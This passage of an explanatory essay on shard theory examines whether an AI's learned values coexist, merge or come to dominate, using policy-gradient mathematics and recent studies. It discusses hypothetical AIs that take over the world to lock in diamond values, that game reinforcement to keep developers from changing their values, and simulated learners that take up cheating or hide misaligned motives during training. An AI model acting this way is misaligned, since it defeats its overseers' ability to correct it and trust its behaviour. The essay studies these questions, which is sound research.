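In the discussion that followed, Vladimir Nesov gave the standard reason to expect wrapper-minds anyway, which is that consistent decision-making seems to imply one fixed goal. Nesov also said that an AI with varied values might build a wrapper-mind without becoming one, because a system with a fixed goal would waste fewer of the universe's resources. Nesov did not fully endorse these reasons. Turner considered them very little evidence and said that nobody seemed to have observed a trained system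 with a single goal active in every context.

Even perfectly consistent behaviour would not show that one shard had come to dominate. A commenter on nostalgebraist's essay compared the question to classical physics, where physicists can describe the same motion either by forces acting from moment to moment or by a quantity that the whole path minimises. In the same way, a civilisation of many people who bargained well could look from outside as if it had one goal. Pope similarly described consistency in a person as a negotiated balance among all their values.

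However, bargaining requires each party to have some power. Rob Bensinger, in an answer to *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, imagined Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice and werewolf Alice want different things and act in different contexts. If human Alice becomes capable enough, she will want to chain the werewolf up or cure herself. Or the two could agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal, so that they stop undoing each other's work. Having separate contexts doesn't protect the werewolf, because human Alice can act before the moon rises. In the same way, a shard that plans can act against a shard that only reacts before the situation that triggers the reactive shard comes up.

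### Why other shards might survive

One reader of Chan's theses asked why the other shards should survive in any significant form if the more agentic ones win. Another commenter replied that shards do the agent's planning. Different shards take part when the agent makes a plan, judges it and acts, so greater agency does not require a separate agent that replaces them. This reply explains how a planner could be made of shards, but leaves open whether the candy shard would have any influence on the plans.

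*What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* also asks whether shard theory describes only a stage before agentic shards take control. One respondent says shard theory fairly describes how current language models make decisions, and is a better theory of animals than of adult people. The respondent expects smarter systems that reflect on themselves to become maximisers of whatever goal, or collection of goals, has won a complex competition. The winner could therefore be a coalition of shards rather than a single one.

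Another reader asked what would stop alien shards in an AI from extinguishing a few human-like ones. The respondent said nothing would, except the human-like shards promoting their own interests with some success. The respondent saw grounds for optimism in humans, who keep a complex balance of values and would be careful about letting anyone alter it. People might collapse onto one part of their values if they could understand and edit their own minds, the respondent conceded, but this seemed unlikely. Because people have never been able to edit their minds this way, the variety of values they have now is limited evidence about a system that can.

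Pope's answer to *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* describes how older values could limit a new one. Suppose someone who believes in being kind and not stealing adopts utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the greatest total well-being, to decide which charity to support. Utilitarianism also has implications for stealing and kindness, so it could displace the older values there. Pope expects the person to look for cases where utilitarianism clashes with those values. They might then modify it, confine it to questions such as charity, or reject it. But the new principle sometimes prevails, as it did in the case of Filan's veganism.

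### Avoiding a takeover

Steven Byrnes gives the example of cocaine to make the same point that Udell makes with heroin. Byrnes has avoided cocaine all his life because he knows he would become addicted, so he never forms a strong cocaine shard. The argument that the most rewarding behaviour must eventually win assumes that the learner will try it often enough, but a learner who foresees the effect can choose not to try it.

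Byrnes suggested that developers could give a young AI the same protection by keeping it away from opportunities to tamper with its own reward until it understood the danger, and then relying on it to avoid them. Lawrence Chan was less confident, since an agent selected hard enough for earning some reward may come to care about that reward. Byrnes argued only that the plan might work, and both agreed that failure was possible but not inevitable.

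The man who avoids the candy shop and the man who avoids cocaine both use avoidance to shape their values. Avoiding the candy shop helps one shard weaken another, while avoiding cocaine protects a whole set of values from a new one. The effect depends on how many shards influence the planning. If only the health shard does, avoidance will serve health at the expense of everything else, but if friendship and work also shape the man's plans, they can keep him from dropping his friends for the gym.

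An AI's foresight can also make a shard's early lead permanent. In Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, developers train an AI early on to value diamonds above all else, and keep that value in place until the AI can manage changes to its own values. The AI then takes over the world and locks in values centred on diamonds. Turner aimed for a powerful diamond shard, but not necessarily the only shard, so the agent would have one dominant value and others might survive with little power.

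To protect its values, an agent must also predict how reinforcement will change it. Suppose an AI likes raspberries and knows that its developers will reward it heavily for picking blueberries. If picking blueberries would strengthen a taste for them, it should avoid them. But if it picks them only to stop the developers from changing it, the reward might strengthen that plan and leave its taste for raspberries intact. Whether it should pick the blueberries therefore depends on credit assignment.

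## The view that shards merge into broader values

Lawrence Chan, who listed "agentic shards will seize power" among the theses of shard theory, was unsure that the process would look like a power grab. He expected agents to become more coherent over time, but thought this might happen because shards merge and reconcile. Shards could merge because the learner finds a simpler value that covers several old ones, or because they bargain with each other.

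### How narrow values become a broad one

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, describes the first route in *Value systematization* (2023). He defines value systematization as the process by which an agent learns to represent its previous values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader ones. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they began treating Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest example with values is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and come to care mainly about total welfare, which covers many of those intuitions.

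Suppose a girl learns to thank people for presents, not to interrupt, not to comment on anyone's appearance, and to lower her voice in church. Her parents praise her for each on different occasions, so she has four small shards, each active in its own contexts.

One day she sees that a classmate is about to give a speech with spinach in his teeth. She should keep quiet under her rule about appearance, but she can see that he will be embarrassed. She has noticed that most of her rules keep people from feeling hurt, so she whispers to him. He is grateful, which reinforces the concern for his feelings that made her speak. The same concern later guides her with a boy whose dog has died, a situation none of her rules covers. It is rewarded in more contexts than any single rule is, and she gradually begins to see the rules as rough guides to sparing people's feelings.

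She also loses some of what her old rules covered. Concern for other people's feelings gives her no reason to lower her voice in an empty church, where there is nobody to disturb, or to avoid making fun of a classmate's looks if he will never hear about it.

Putting a value into words may speed up the merging of shards. A reader of Tim Hua's *People Can Start Investigating AI Value Reflection and Systematization* described someone who feels bad when people and some animals suffer, and who sums this up as "I don't like it when other beings feel bad". After repeating it often enough, the person may start to feel bad about shrimp, which they never did before. The reader called the example cartoonish and had not thought of an experiment to test it.

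A simpler description doesn't always change the value. One of Ngo's critics imagined an AI whose goal is to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers one to ten. A smarter version represents the goal as picking an even number but makes the same choices. If the range grows to twenty, however, only the new description allows 12. A merged value can therefore lead to the same choices as the original values in familiar contexts but different choices in new ones.

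### What favours merging and what resists it

Ngo describes systematization as a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, which means preserving existing values and goals. Training a neural network could encourage both. It favours simple solutions, and weight decay usually adds to this. But it also changes the network in small steps, so the network's values should change slowly by default.

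People differ in how they make this trade-off, and the same person can make it differently for different subjects. Ngo notes that we often want to systematize our morals but rarely our taste in food. He expects early AGIs to be more conservative than people, because brains are more limited in size and data and so need to simplify more. The merging could then stop while an AI still has several broad values.

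A value left out of a merger may be at risk of being dropped. If nine of an agent's ten values merge, the tenth accounts for much of the remaining complexity, so dropping it would simplify the agent's values considerably. Ngo calls this narrowing of values "value concretization". It can also narrow a single broad value. For example, an AI that values acquiring resources may come to value only money if it then trains only in settings where money is the sole resource.

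A commenter on Ngo's essay asked why an agent that values three things for their own sake would replace them with a fourth. It might use the fourth as a shortcut but would keep checking it against the originals. Someone who loves Alice and Bob, for example, might work to improve the whole economy for their sake without coming to love the economy. The commenter thought that people drift towards the broader value only because they lose track of which value was the means to the other, and that an ideal agent would not make this mistake.

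Ngo answered that the old values are often too vague to preserve. A rule against lying doesn't settle what counts as a lie, or what to do when honesty conflicts with another rule. A capable mind will notice and fill such gaps, and doing so can change the rule.

This explains why old values change, but not why several should become one. Another commenter pointed out that a person can settle a conflict between two rules by adding an exception, so that each rule applies in different situations. The rules then multiply and become more detailed, as they do for expert chess players. Exceptions take up memory, so whether a learner merges its values or adds exceptions probably depends on how strongly it favours simplicity. Ngo agrees that the whole account is very speculative.

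### Bargaining among shards

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* describes the second route. By the time Turner's imagined AI can manage changes to its own values, it has shards for diamonds, power, reward, games and human approval. One part of the diamond shard favours acquiring diamonds and is active in most situations, while another favours looking at diamonds and is active only when some are nearby.

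These parts can interfere with each other. The AI might go to look at some nearby diamonds and miss a brief chance to acquire a hundred more from far away. If it had acquired the distant ones first, it could still have looked at the nearby ones afterwards. Economists would call that change of order a Pareto improvement, which makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

The AI can see this because it has learned to predict its own shards. It therefore rewrites itself to follow a single utility function in every context. Turner calls this a "values handshake".

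The handshake may not be fair, because only shards that are active at the time influence it. In Turner's list, the game-winning subshard is active only during a game, so it may have no influence if the AI settles its values while planning a diamond mine. Turner also expects the parts of the diamond shard that pursue diamonds most aggressively to dominate by then.

How much each party keeps also depends on what it wants. Ngo has since illustrated this with Alice and Bob, who both want cake and merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Let x be Alice's fraction of the cake and w her weight. If each of them values every slice equally, the merged agent maximises

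w·x + (1 − w)·(1 − x).

With w = 0.6, this total keeps rising as x rises, so Alice gets the whole cake. The result is different if each extra slice matters less than the one before. With logarithmic utilities, the agent maximises

w·ln(x) + (1 − w)·ln(1 − x),

which is highest at x = w. Alice then gets 60 per cent and Bob 40. The same weights produce a takeover in one case and a compromise in the other. Pope's observation that people care less about each further unit of a good is therefore a reason to expect human values to share control, but an AI's shards may not work this way.

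*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats an agent as a combination of subagents, each with its own probabilities, and draws on two standard rules for pooling those probabilities. The linear rule averages them. The logarithmic rule raises each probability to the power of its subagent's weight, multiplies the results and rescales them to add up to one.

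Suppose a woman's work shard gives a 60 per cent probability to staying late at the office, 1 per cent to a friend's party and 39 per cent to dinner with a colleague who is also a friend. Her friendship shard gives those options 1, 60 and 39 per cent. With equal weights, the linear rule gives the dinner a probability of 39 per cent and the logarithmic rule about 72 per cent. The logarithmic rule also rules out any option to which a shard with a positive weight gives zero probability, so even a weak shard can keep some control.

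In *Coalitional agency* (2024), Ngo describes an agent whose goals bargain with one another and with a higher-level goal of making them all more systematic. A crude goal that secured influence early can keep it, just as Ngo's childhood goals still affect what he does as an adult.

Such a bargain could fail because a later, smarter version of the agent may have good reason to break a promise that an earlier version made by mistake. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's promises has little reason to expect its future self to keep its own, and that a more capable agent can usually keep old promises with little sacrifice. He presents this as a question for research and has no proof that such bargains would last.

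### Soares's objection and Turner's reply

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, doubted that Turner's AI would still value diamonds after reflection. He argued that only some of its shards would concern diamonds, while many others would concern thinking itself. The shards' final form would depend heavily on how the AI resolved conflicts among them.

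Soares gave a human example. Most people probably could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but a person can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant people, or to care less about the people in front of them. The person's present shards don't determine which they choose. The strength of a feeling doesn't necessarily settle the matter either. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet on reflection keep the unease rather than the enjoyment.

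Turner agreed that reflection could be sensitive in this way and that the subject needs more work, such as a mathematical theory of value coalitions. But he saw a simple reason for the diamond value to survive. An AI that decides mainly by how many diamonds a plan will produce can foresee that it would produce fewer if it gave up this value, so it will not choose to do that.

He also distinguished values that directly oppose each other from values that only compete for resources. The enjoyment of mocking a rival group directly opposes kindness, so stronger shards may remove it. A shard for making staples competes with a diamond shard only for materials and energy, so the two could trade, with each using the comets best suited to its product.

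Turner's reply works if the diamond shard already guides the AI's thinking about its own values. One commenter suggested treating self-reflection as just another context, and asked how much rewarding the AI for reaching diamonds in mazes would activate the diamond shard during self-reflection. Another expected reflection to favour the few shards most closely tied to it, such as curiosity or power-seeking. On this view, the AI would treat its other shards as quirks to plan around, as a person might treat an urge to eat ice cream whenever they see it. Soares's objection therefore remains strong for an AI whose shards are evenly balanced, or whose diamond shard is active mainly in mazes.

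### Telling a merger from a takeover

Ngo warns that negotiations among shards could leave some of them with almost no power. He describes someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever it is useful. She could say that her honesty has merged into a broader concern for welfare, but honesty no longer has an independent influence on what she does.

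In a merger, unlike a takeover, the old value still changes behaviour in its old contexts. For example, a girl who still lowers her voice in an empty church has kept part of her old rule about being quiet there. Or suppose someone who valued honesty has become a utilitarian. She would usually tell the truth anyway, because lies often backfire, so the test is whether she would still tell the truth when a lie would do slightly more good. If she would once have given up £100 of benefit to others to avoid a particular lie and would now give up £60, honesty still has much of its earlier influence on her. If she would give up nothing, the broader value has taken over. Mergers are a matter of degree because the amount she would give up can fall anywhere in this range.

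Looking at a network's circuits may not settle whether its early shards still exist as separate values. A commenter on Turner's diamond story suggested that successful subnetworks might reuse parts of less effective ones early in training. The old circuits would survive inside the new ones, but the value they once supported could be gone.

A model's stated values are also weak evidence. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The prompts started empty, and each model could stop when it judged that further changes wouldn't help. Across 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in all six models' prompts, and they persisted through a run of more than 100 revisions, although the wording changed. This is some evidence against a quick collapse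 into one stated value. But the models' parameters did not change, and Stroganov measured the values in the prompts, not the models' behavior.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, often brought up values such as power and achievement in its reasoning and then took no position on them in its reply. Counting the values in its reasoning would therefore overstate how many affect what it does.

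Tests of models' choices suggest that any merger is incomplete. *Incoherent Values?* looks for preference cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no single fixed ranking could produce. It concludes that language models are still some way from fully coherent. But a well-organised coalition of shards could also avoid such cycles, so passing the test would not prove that the shards had merged.

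Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, found something closer to a partial merger. They tested whether language models keep moral, grammatical and economic value apart, and found that moral value influenced the models' judgements of the other two more than it influences people's. This excess influence disappeared when they removed the internal activity associated with morality, so the models had evidently kept some separate sense of grammatical and economic value. However, these are judgements of how good something is, and a model can judge a sentence to be good without pursuing good sentences as a goal.

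## What the mathematics of reinforcement predicts

The candy-shop example assumed that the health shard's logit rose at a steady rate. Under a policy gradient, the rate depends on how much reward an option earns and how often the learner already chooses it. The equations therefore bear on the main disagreement between the coexistence and dominance views, which is whether reinforcement favours shards that are already strong.

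### Two options in one context

Suppose a learner has two options in a single context. They might be two actions, or two shards that would each handle the situation differently. Option 1 earns an average reward of r₁ and option 2 an average of r₂. The logits θ₁ and θ₂ give the options probabilities p₁ and p₂ through the softmax rule, so the learner's average reward is

J = p₁·r₁ + p₂·r₂.

A policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to the effect that a small change in it would have on J. Under the softmax rule, a small increase in θ₁ raises p₁ by p₁·p₂ times the increase and lowers p₂ by the same amount. J therefore responds at the rate p₁·p₂·(r₁ − r₂), and θ₁ moves at that rate. θ₂ moves equally fast in the opposite direction, so the gap θ₂ − θ₁ changes at the rate

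2·p₁·p₂·(r₂ − r₁).

The rewards alone determine the direction of change. If option 2 earns more, it gains on option 1 however rarely the learner chooses it. The probabilities of choosing each option affect the speed of change, which is highest when the two are equally likely. The table shows what happens when option 2 earns 0.5 more than option 1. The times assume a learning rate of 1, and a rate of 0.1 would make them ten times as long.

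| Share of option 1 | Rate at which option 2 gains | Time until the two are level |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 13 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 108 |
| 99.9% | 0.0010 | 1,013 |

Each tenfold increase in the odds against option 2 makes its recovery take roughly ten times as long. A dominant option can delay a better one for a long time, but it cannot stop it on average over all the choices the learner might make.

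This slowness comes from the learning rule. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* that a softmax policy gradient multiplies each logit's change by that option's probability. The replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how strategies spread through a population, lacks this factor when written in terms of logits. Under it, the gap would change at a rate of 0.5 whatever the odds, and option 2 would recover from 1 per cent in about 9 units of time instead of 108.

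Matching pennies, a game in which the learner wins by showing the same side of a coin as its opponent, illustrates the difference. The opponent showed heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails from then on. By the switch, the softmax learner had almost stopped playing tails, and it was slow to start again. It did much worse when it could also forfeit a round, and its shortfall compared with playing tails throughout then grew in proportion to the length of the game. Hedge, an algorithm closely related to the replicator equation, had a shortfall that stayed constant.

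### Equal rewards and chance

If the two options earn the same reward, the expected change in the gap is zero, however likely the learner is to choose each one. A learner that already chooses option 1 nine times out of ten has no tendency to choose it even more often.

Chance can still move the odds. In the simplest version of REINFORCE, each rewarded choice raises the logit of the chosen option and lowers the other. With a reward of 1 for either choice and odds of 90:10, each choice of option 1 widens the gap between the logits by 0.2, and each choice of option 2 narrows it by 1.8. Option 1 is chosen nine times as often, so the average change is zero. But if option 2 happens not to come up for a while, the odds drift further towards option 1. Most practical methods subtract the average reward first, which removes this drift when both options always earn the same reward, but not when rewards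 vary from one attempt to the next.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this effect to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. It analyses GRPO, a policy-gradient method common in training language models. In GRPO, the model answers the same prompt several times, and training strengthens the answers that score above the group's average. The fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group's size, so increasing the group from 4 answers to 64 cuts them to a quarter.

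### What a third option changes

Most tasks also offer a way to fail, and this gives the incumbent a real advantage. With any number of options, the logit of option i changes at the rate

pᵢ·(rᵢ − J).

Suppose options 1 and 2 both earn r, and a third option earns less. The gap between the two good options, θ₁ − θ₂, then changes at the rate (p₁ − p₂)·(r − J). As long as the learner sometimes chooses the third option, the average reward J is below r, and whichever good option is more common increases its lead because the learner tries it more often and so reinforces it more.

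For example, suppose a learner starts out succeeding by one method 30 per cent of the time and by another 20 per cent, and failing the other half of the time. Success by either method earns the same reward of 1, and failure earns 0. At the start, the first method accounts for 60 per cent of the successes. Its share rises to about 83 per cent by the time failures have fallen to 1 per cent of attempts, and to about 93 per cent by the time they reach 0.1 per cent.

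*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a softmax mixture of fixed policies, those that earn less than the best disappear in the long run. It also proves that if two equally good policies start out unequal, the ratio between them always grows. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) derives a similar formula for GRPO and simulates a learner with three correct outputs that started out equally likely. Training amplified whichever output the learner happened to sample more often, until an arbitrary one came to dominate.

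Whether reinforcement favours one shard or sustains many also depends on the learning rule. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) models three training methods with a replicator-like equation. In this analysis, STaR, which trains a model on its own correct answers, causes the correct solution with an early lead to displace all the others. GRPO leaves the relative probabilities of correct solutions unchanged, apart from random drift. DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, makes the preferred answers more equally likely.

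Their result for GRPO conflicts with that of Lochab and colleagues because only one of the two analyses includes the extra factor that Hennes and colleagues identified when it converts an update into new probabilities. A language model has no separate logit for each way of solving a problem, so neither analysis describes it exactly. The mathematics gives a reason to expect an early lead to grow but does not prove that it must.

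### Geodesic's models of starting conditions

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (Geodesic) simulates several cases of this kind. With two equally good options and a worse one, the good option that started out more likely came to dominate. When the two good options started out equally likely, separate runs ended with very different results, depending on what the learner happened to try early on. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduced this variation.

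In another simulation, the two successful options earned different rewards. Doing the task faithfully worked 80 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 0.8, while cheating always earned 1. The learner took up cheating when the two options began equally likely, but first took up the faithful approach when cheating began rare enough.

The logit formula shows why. Suppose the learner starts with a 9 per cent chance of working faithfully, a 1 per cent chance of cheating and a 90 per cent chance of failing, and failure earns nothing. The average reward is 0.082. The logit for faithful work then rises at about 0.065, roughly seven times as fast as the logit for cheating, at about 0.009, even though faithful work earns less. The logit for faithful work eventually falls, once cheating is more than four times as common as failure, because the average reward then exceeds the 0.8 that faithful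 work earns.

In Geodesic's simulation, enough further training led the learner to cheat. With small batches, some runs began cheating early, even from starting points that had looked safe in the version without sampling noise. A good starting point therefore made early cheating less likely but did not prevent cheating in the long run.

A learner can take a very long time to move from a mediocre option to the best one. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) describes a trap in which bad options strengthen a mediocre one. Its example has three options, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Once the learner nearly always chooses the middle option, the best option gains on it only if the learner tries the best at least four times as often as the worst. Otherwise, the occasional very bad result lowers the average reward, and the learner reinforces the middle option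 for beating that average. A learner that started with probabilities of 1, 5 and 94 per cent needed more than 7,000 updates to get past the middle option.

Mei and Osband also tested a modified rule that gives more weight to unexpected successes and less to rare failures, and it escaped far sooner. They proved that this rule always reaches the best option when each situation has its own parameters, but constructed a case with shared parameters where it can get stuck.

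Geodesic's last simulation concerns motives, which the reward does not measure. The learner has an ineffective, an aligned and a misaligned pattern of thought. The aligned and misaligned patterns work equally well on the training task but produce different behavior in new situations. Geodesic started three runs with different proportions of these two patterns. The runs' success rates were indistinguishable throughout training, yet only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern behaved well in new situations. If shards work like this, one shard could displace another without any visible change in the model's behavior during training.

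Geodesic says that these models do not prove that the same thing happens in language models. The mathematical models have only three options and a single task, and their results depend on the softmax rule.

### Whether the learner still tries the rival

All these recoveries require the learner to keep trying the better option, and in principle it does. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) uses a proof that REINFORCE with a softmax policy and bounded updates will try every option infinitely often with probability one.

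Real training runs are finite. If an option has a probability of 1 per cent and the learner makes a group of eight attempts at each problem, only about 8 per cent of groups will contain that option. Lochab and colleagues conclude that recovery is unlikely once an option's probability is well below one divided by the group size.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many chances a rare option needs. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text games. In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the way, and a key opens it four times out of five. In some games the lock has changed, and only a hammer works. After the key fails twice, switching to the hammer is usually the better choice. The researchers wrote all the training games, so they could set how often a model saw this happen.

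They then trained the models further with GRPO. When the switch appeared in 1 of every 23 such decisions in the original games, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. In those 90 runs, training reduced the hammer's small probability by between a quarter and a half.

This decline is consistent with the result that a better option gains in expectation. As in the 90:10 example, a common option can gain through many small steps, while a rare one depends on a few large ones. In a run where the large steps never happen, the rare option declines, even though its average over all possible runs would rise.

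Before training, the researchers calculated how many groups of attempts should include at least one in which the model switched and won, and this number predicted how likely a run was to learn to switch. A run had a one in ten chance with about 10 such groups, an even chance with about 35, and a nine in ten chance with about 80. The rule held across 400 runs. When the researchers gave some of the failed cases four or eight times as much training, the rule predicted that 15.1 of those 20 runs would succeed, and 15 did.

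Larger groups did not help when the total number of attempts stayed the same. Nine of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. A second success in the same group added little to the first, and larger groups meant fewer groups. Developers who enlarge groups to reduce random drift may therefore give a rare option fewer chances to recover, unless they also increase the number of attempts.

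In most runs, the model learned to switch for all nine kinds of obstacle or for none. The models evidently did not learn about each kind separately, although the equations so far assume that they do.

### Two shards in two contexts

Suppose context A makes up 90 per cent of a learner's episodes and context B the remaining 10 per cent. Shard 1 does well in A and shard 2 does well in B:

| | Reward in A | Reward in B |
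|---|---|---|
| Shard 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Shard 2 | 0.2 | 1 |

If the learner has separate parameters for each context, the two-option formula applies within each context, multiplied by how often that context occurs. At even odds, shard 1 gains on shard 2 in A at a rate of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36 and falls behind it in B at a rate of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03. Learning is twelve times slower in B, but each shard ends up in control of one context. One would expect this result from Pope and Turner's argument from context.

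If the learner has only shared parameters, it must use the same odds in both contexts, so the outcome depends on each shard's average reward over all episodes. Shard 1 averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94, and shard 2 averages 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28. Shard 1 therefore comes to dominate in both contexts, even though shard 2's reward in B is two and a half times as high. The learner's average reward ends up at 0.94, when 1.0 was possible. With these rewards, shard 1 dominates both contexts whenever A makes up more than 43 per cent of the episodes.

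A neural network is likely to have both parameters shared across contexts and parameters specific to one context. Suppose each logit is the sum of a shared part and a context-specific part, with equal learning rates and even odds at the start. Experience in A moves the shared part towards shard 1 at a rate of 0.36, and experience in B moves it towards shard 2 at 0.03, for a net rate of 0.33 towards shard 1. Experience in B also moves the B-specific part towards shard 2 at 0.03. Shard 1 therefore gains in B at a net rate of 0.30, even though it is the worse choice there.

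Shard 1's gain in B is temporary. As shard 1 takes control of A, little remains to learn there and the pressure from A fades, while the pressure from B lasts as long as both shards are active in B. At a learning rate of 0.1, shard 1's share of B rises from 50 per cent to about 76 per cent after roughly 160 updates, then falls. Shard 2 reaches an equal share after roughly 570 updates and later takes control of B, while shard 1 keeps more than 98 per cent of A. Someone who examined the learner only at update 160 would probably think that shard 1 was taking over.

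Shard 2 can recover only if the learner still tries it in B. At its lowest point in this example, it still controls about a quarter of the episodes in B, which is more than enough for it to recover. If the shared parameters learned much faster than the specific ones, shard 2 could become so rarely active in B that it would have the same problem as the hammer.

The example also assumes that each context occurs at a fixed rate, which an agentic shard might be able to change. If shard 1 could reduce B from 10 per cent of episodes to 1 per cent, much as the health shard reduced visits to the candy shop, all learning in B would be ten times slower. Shard 2 would still become dominant in B eventually, but training might end first.

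### A test with two personas

Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model that comes close to the case with only shared parameters. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labelled "A" correctly and refuses those labelled "B", and Bob does the opposite. The questions were otherwise the same. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

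Reinforcement on questions labelled "A" only, with a reward for correct answers, then led the model to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on the "A" questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on the "B" questions. Training on the "B" questions produced the reverse. When there were twenty characters, each willing to answer questions with three of six labels, training on three labels selected the one character who answered all three.

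The model learned to be Alice on both "A" and "B" questions, though it could have remained undecided on "B" questions. The choice of character therefore seems to have worked like a shared parameter. One variation, in which the characters differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese, gave a slightly different result. Training on "B" questions made the model reason in Chinese on all of them, but it sometimes went back to English on "A" questions, so some of the learning was specific to the context.

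The researchers call their setup deliberately artificial. The model never received rewards for "B" questions during this training, so Bob had no chance to recover. The experiment shows that reinforcement in one context can remove a behaviour from another, but it doesn't test whether both characters would survive if training included both kinds of question.

### Ray interference

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) analyses an example with the same structure as the two-context example. Its learner faces two contexts and has two actions. A different action is correct in each context, and a correct action earns a reward of 1. The learner has some parameters for each context and one preference between the actions, which both contexts share.

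Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of acting correctly in the two contexts. If both contexts are equally common, J₁ changes at a rate proportional to

2·J₁²·(1 − J₁)² − J₁·(1 − J₁)·J₂·(1 − J₂),

and J₂ follows the same equation with the two exchanged. The first term is what the learner gains from practice in that context, and the second is what it loses because of practice in the other. If J₁ is 0.3 and J₂ is 0.05, J₁ rises at a rate of about 0.078 while J₂ falls at about 0.005. The learner gets worse in the second context because it is improving in the first.

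Schaul and colleagues call such a situation "winner-take-all". When performance starts out near zero in both contexts, more than half of the possible starting points are winner-take-all. The effect is temporary, and the only stable end point is success in both contexts. After mastering the first context, the learner goes through a long plateau with almost no progress before it begins to learn the second. With eight contexts, the learner mostly learned the later ones one at a time, and each plateau was much longer than the one before.

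Ray interference requires two conditions. The contexts must share parameters in a way that makes them interfere, and the learner must generate its own training data, so that it learns little about whatever it does badly. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave each context its own parameters, and also when they had the learner choose actions at random during training, so that it kept trying what it had neglected.

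Researchers have since found similar effects in language models. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give a more general formula for how training on one problem affects another. For a small learning rate η, reinforcing answer y to problem x changes the log-probability of answer y′ to problem x′ by about

η · K · A.

Here A is how far the first answer's reward exceeds the average, and K measures how similar the two answers are in the parameters they depend on. If they depend on entirely separate parameters, K is zero. Reinforcing one answer strengthens the other when K is positive and weakens it when K is negative. In experiments that trained models on mathematics problems, most of the reinforcement went to problems that a model could already solve fairly often, and correct answers to other problems became less likely.

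In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one easy problem and one hard one. When the two were unrelated, the model quickly mastered the easy problem and stalled on the hard one. When they were closely related, the model made more progress on the hard problem but still learned it more slowly than when it trained on that problem alone.

These are problems that a model can fail to solve, whereas a shard might have no such measure of success. In both cases, though, reinforcement in a common context can suppress the behavior needed in a rarer one. Whether the loss is temporary depends on how much the two contexts share and whether the learner keeps trying the suppressed behavior.

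### Traits that spread without being rewarded

A shard might also spread because it tends to accompany something else that earns reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer call this trait hitchhiking and describe it with the Price equation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026). The geneticist George Price introduced the equation in 1970 to track how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next.

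Let s be an answer's score for some trait, for example 1 if it is cheerful and 0 if it isn't, and let T be the average of s over all the answers a model might give. An update multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor ω. The new probabilities must still add up to one, so ω has an average of 1 under the old probabilities. If an answer's score also changes by Δs, the new average of the trait is E[ω·(s + Δs)], where E stands for an average under the old probabilities. Subtracting the old average gives

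ΔT = E[ω·s] − E[s] + E[ω·Δs].

Because E[ω] = 1, the first two terms together equal the covariance of ω and s. The equation becomes

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs].

The covariance is positive if the update makes answers with the trait more likely. The other term, called transmission, covers changes in the trait score of the same answer. It is zero if the score depends only on the text, since a cheerful sentence remains cheerful however the model changes, but it may not be zero if the score measures the model's internal activity, because training can change how the model represents that answer.

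For example, suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers are cheerful and an update makes each of them 10 per cent more likely. The cheerful share rises to 44 per cent, and the covariance is 0.04. For a yes-or-no trait like this one, the covariance equals

T·(1 − T)·(ω₁ − ω₀),

where ω₁ and ω₀ are the average factors for answers with and without the trait. T·(1 − T) is the same product of probabilities that slowed the rare option in the softmax formula. It is zero if no answers have the trait, so selection can't create a trait from nothing.

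Soubki and colleagues first tested the idea on a simulated learner with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward. They also gave some answers a trait that had no effect on reward, and made it either more or less common among the better answers. Over 2,000 updates, the trait spread when it was more common among the better answers and declined when it was less common, so training on quality alone was enough to change how common the trait was. The Price equation matched these changes exactly, but the match is uninformative because the equation is true by definition.

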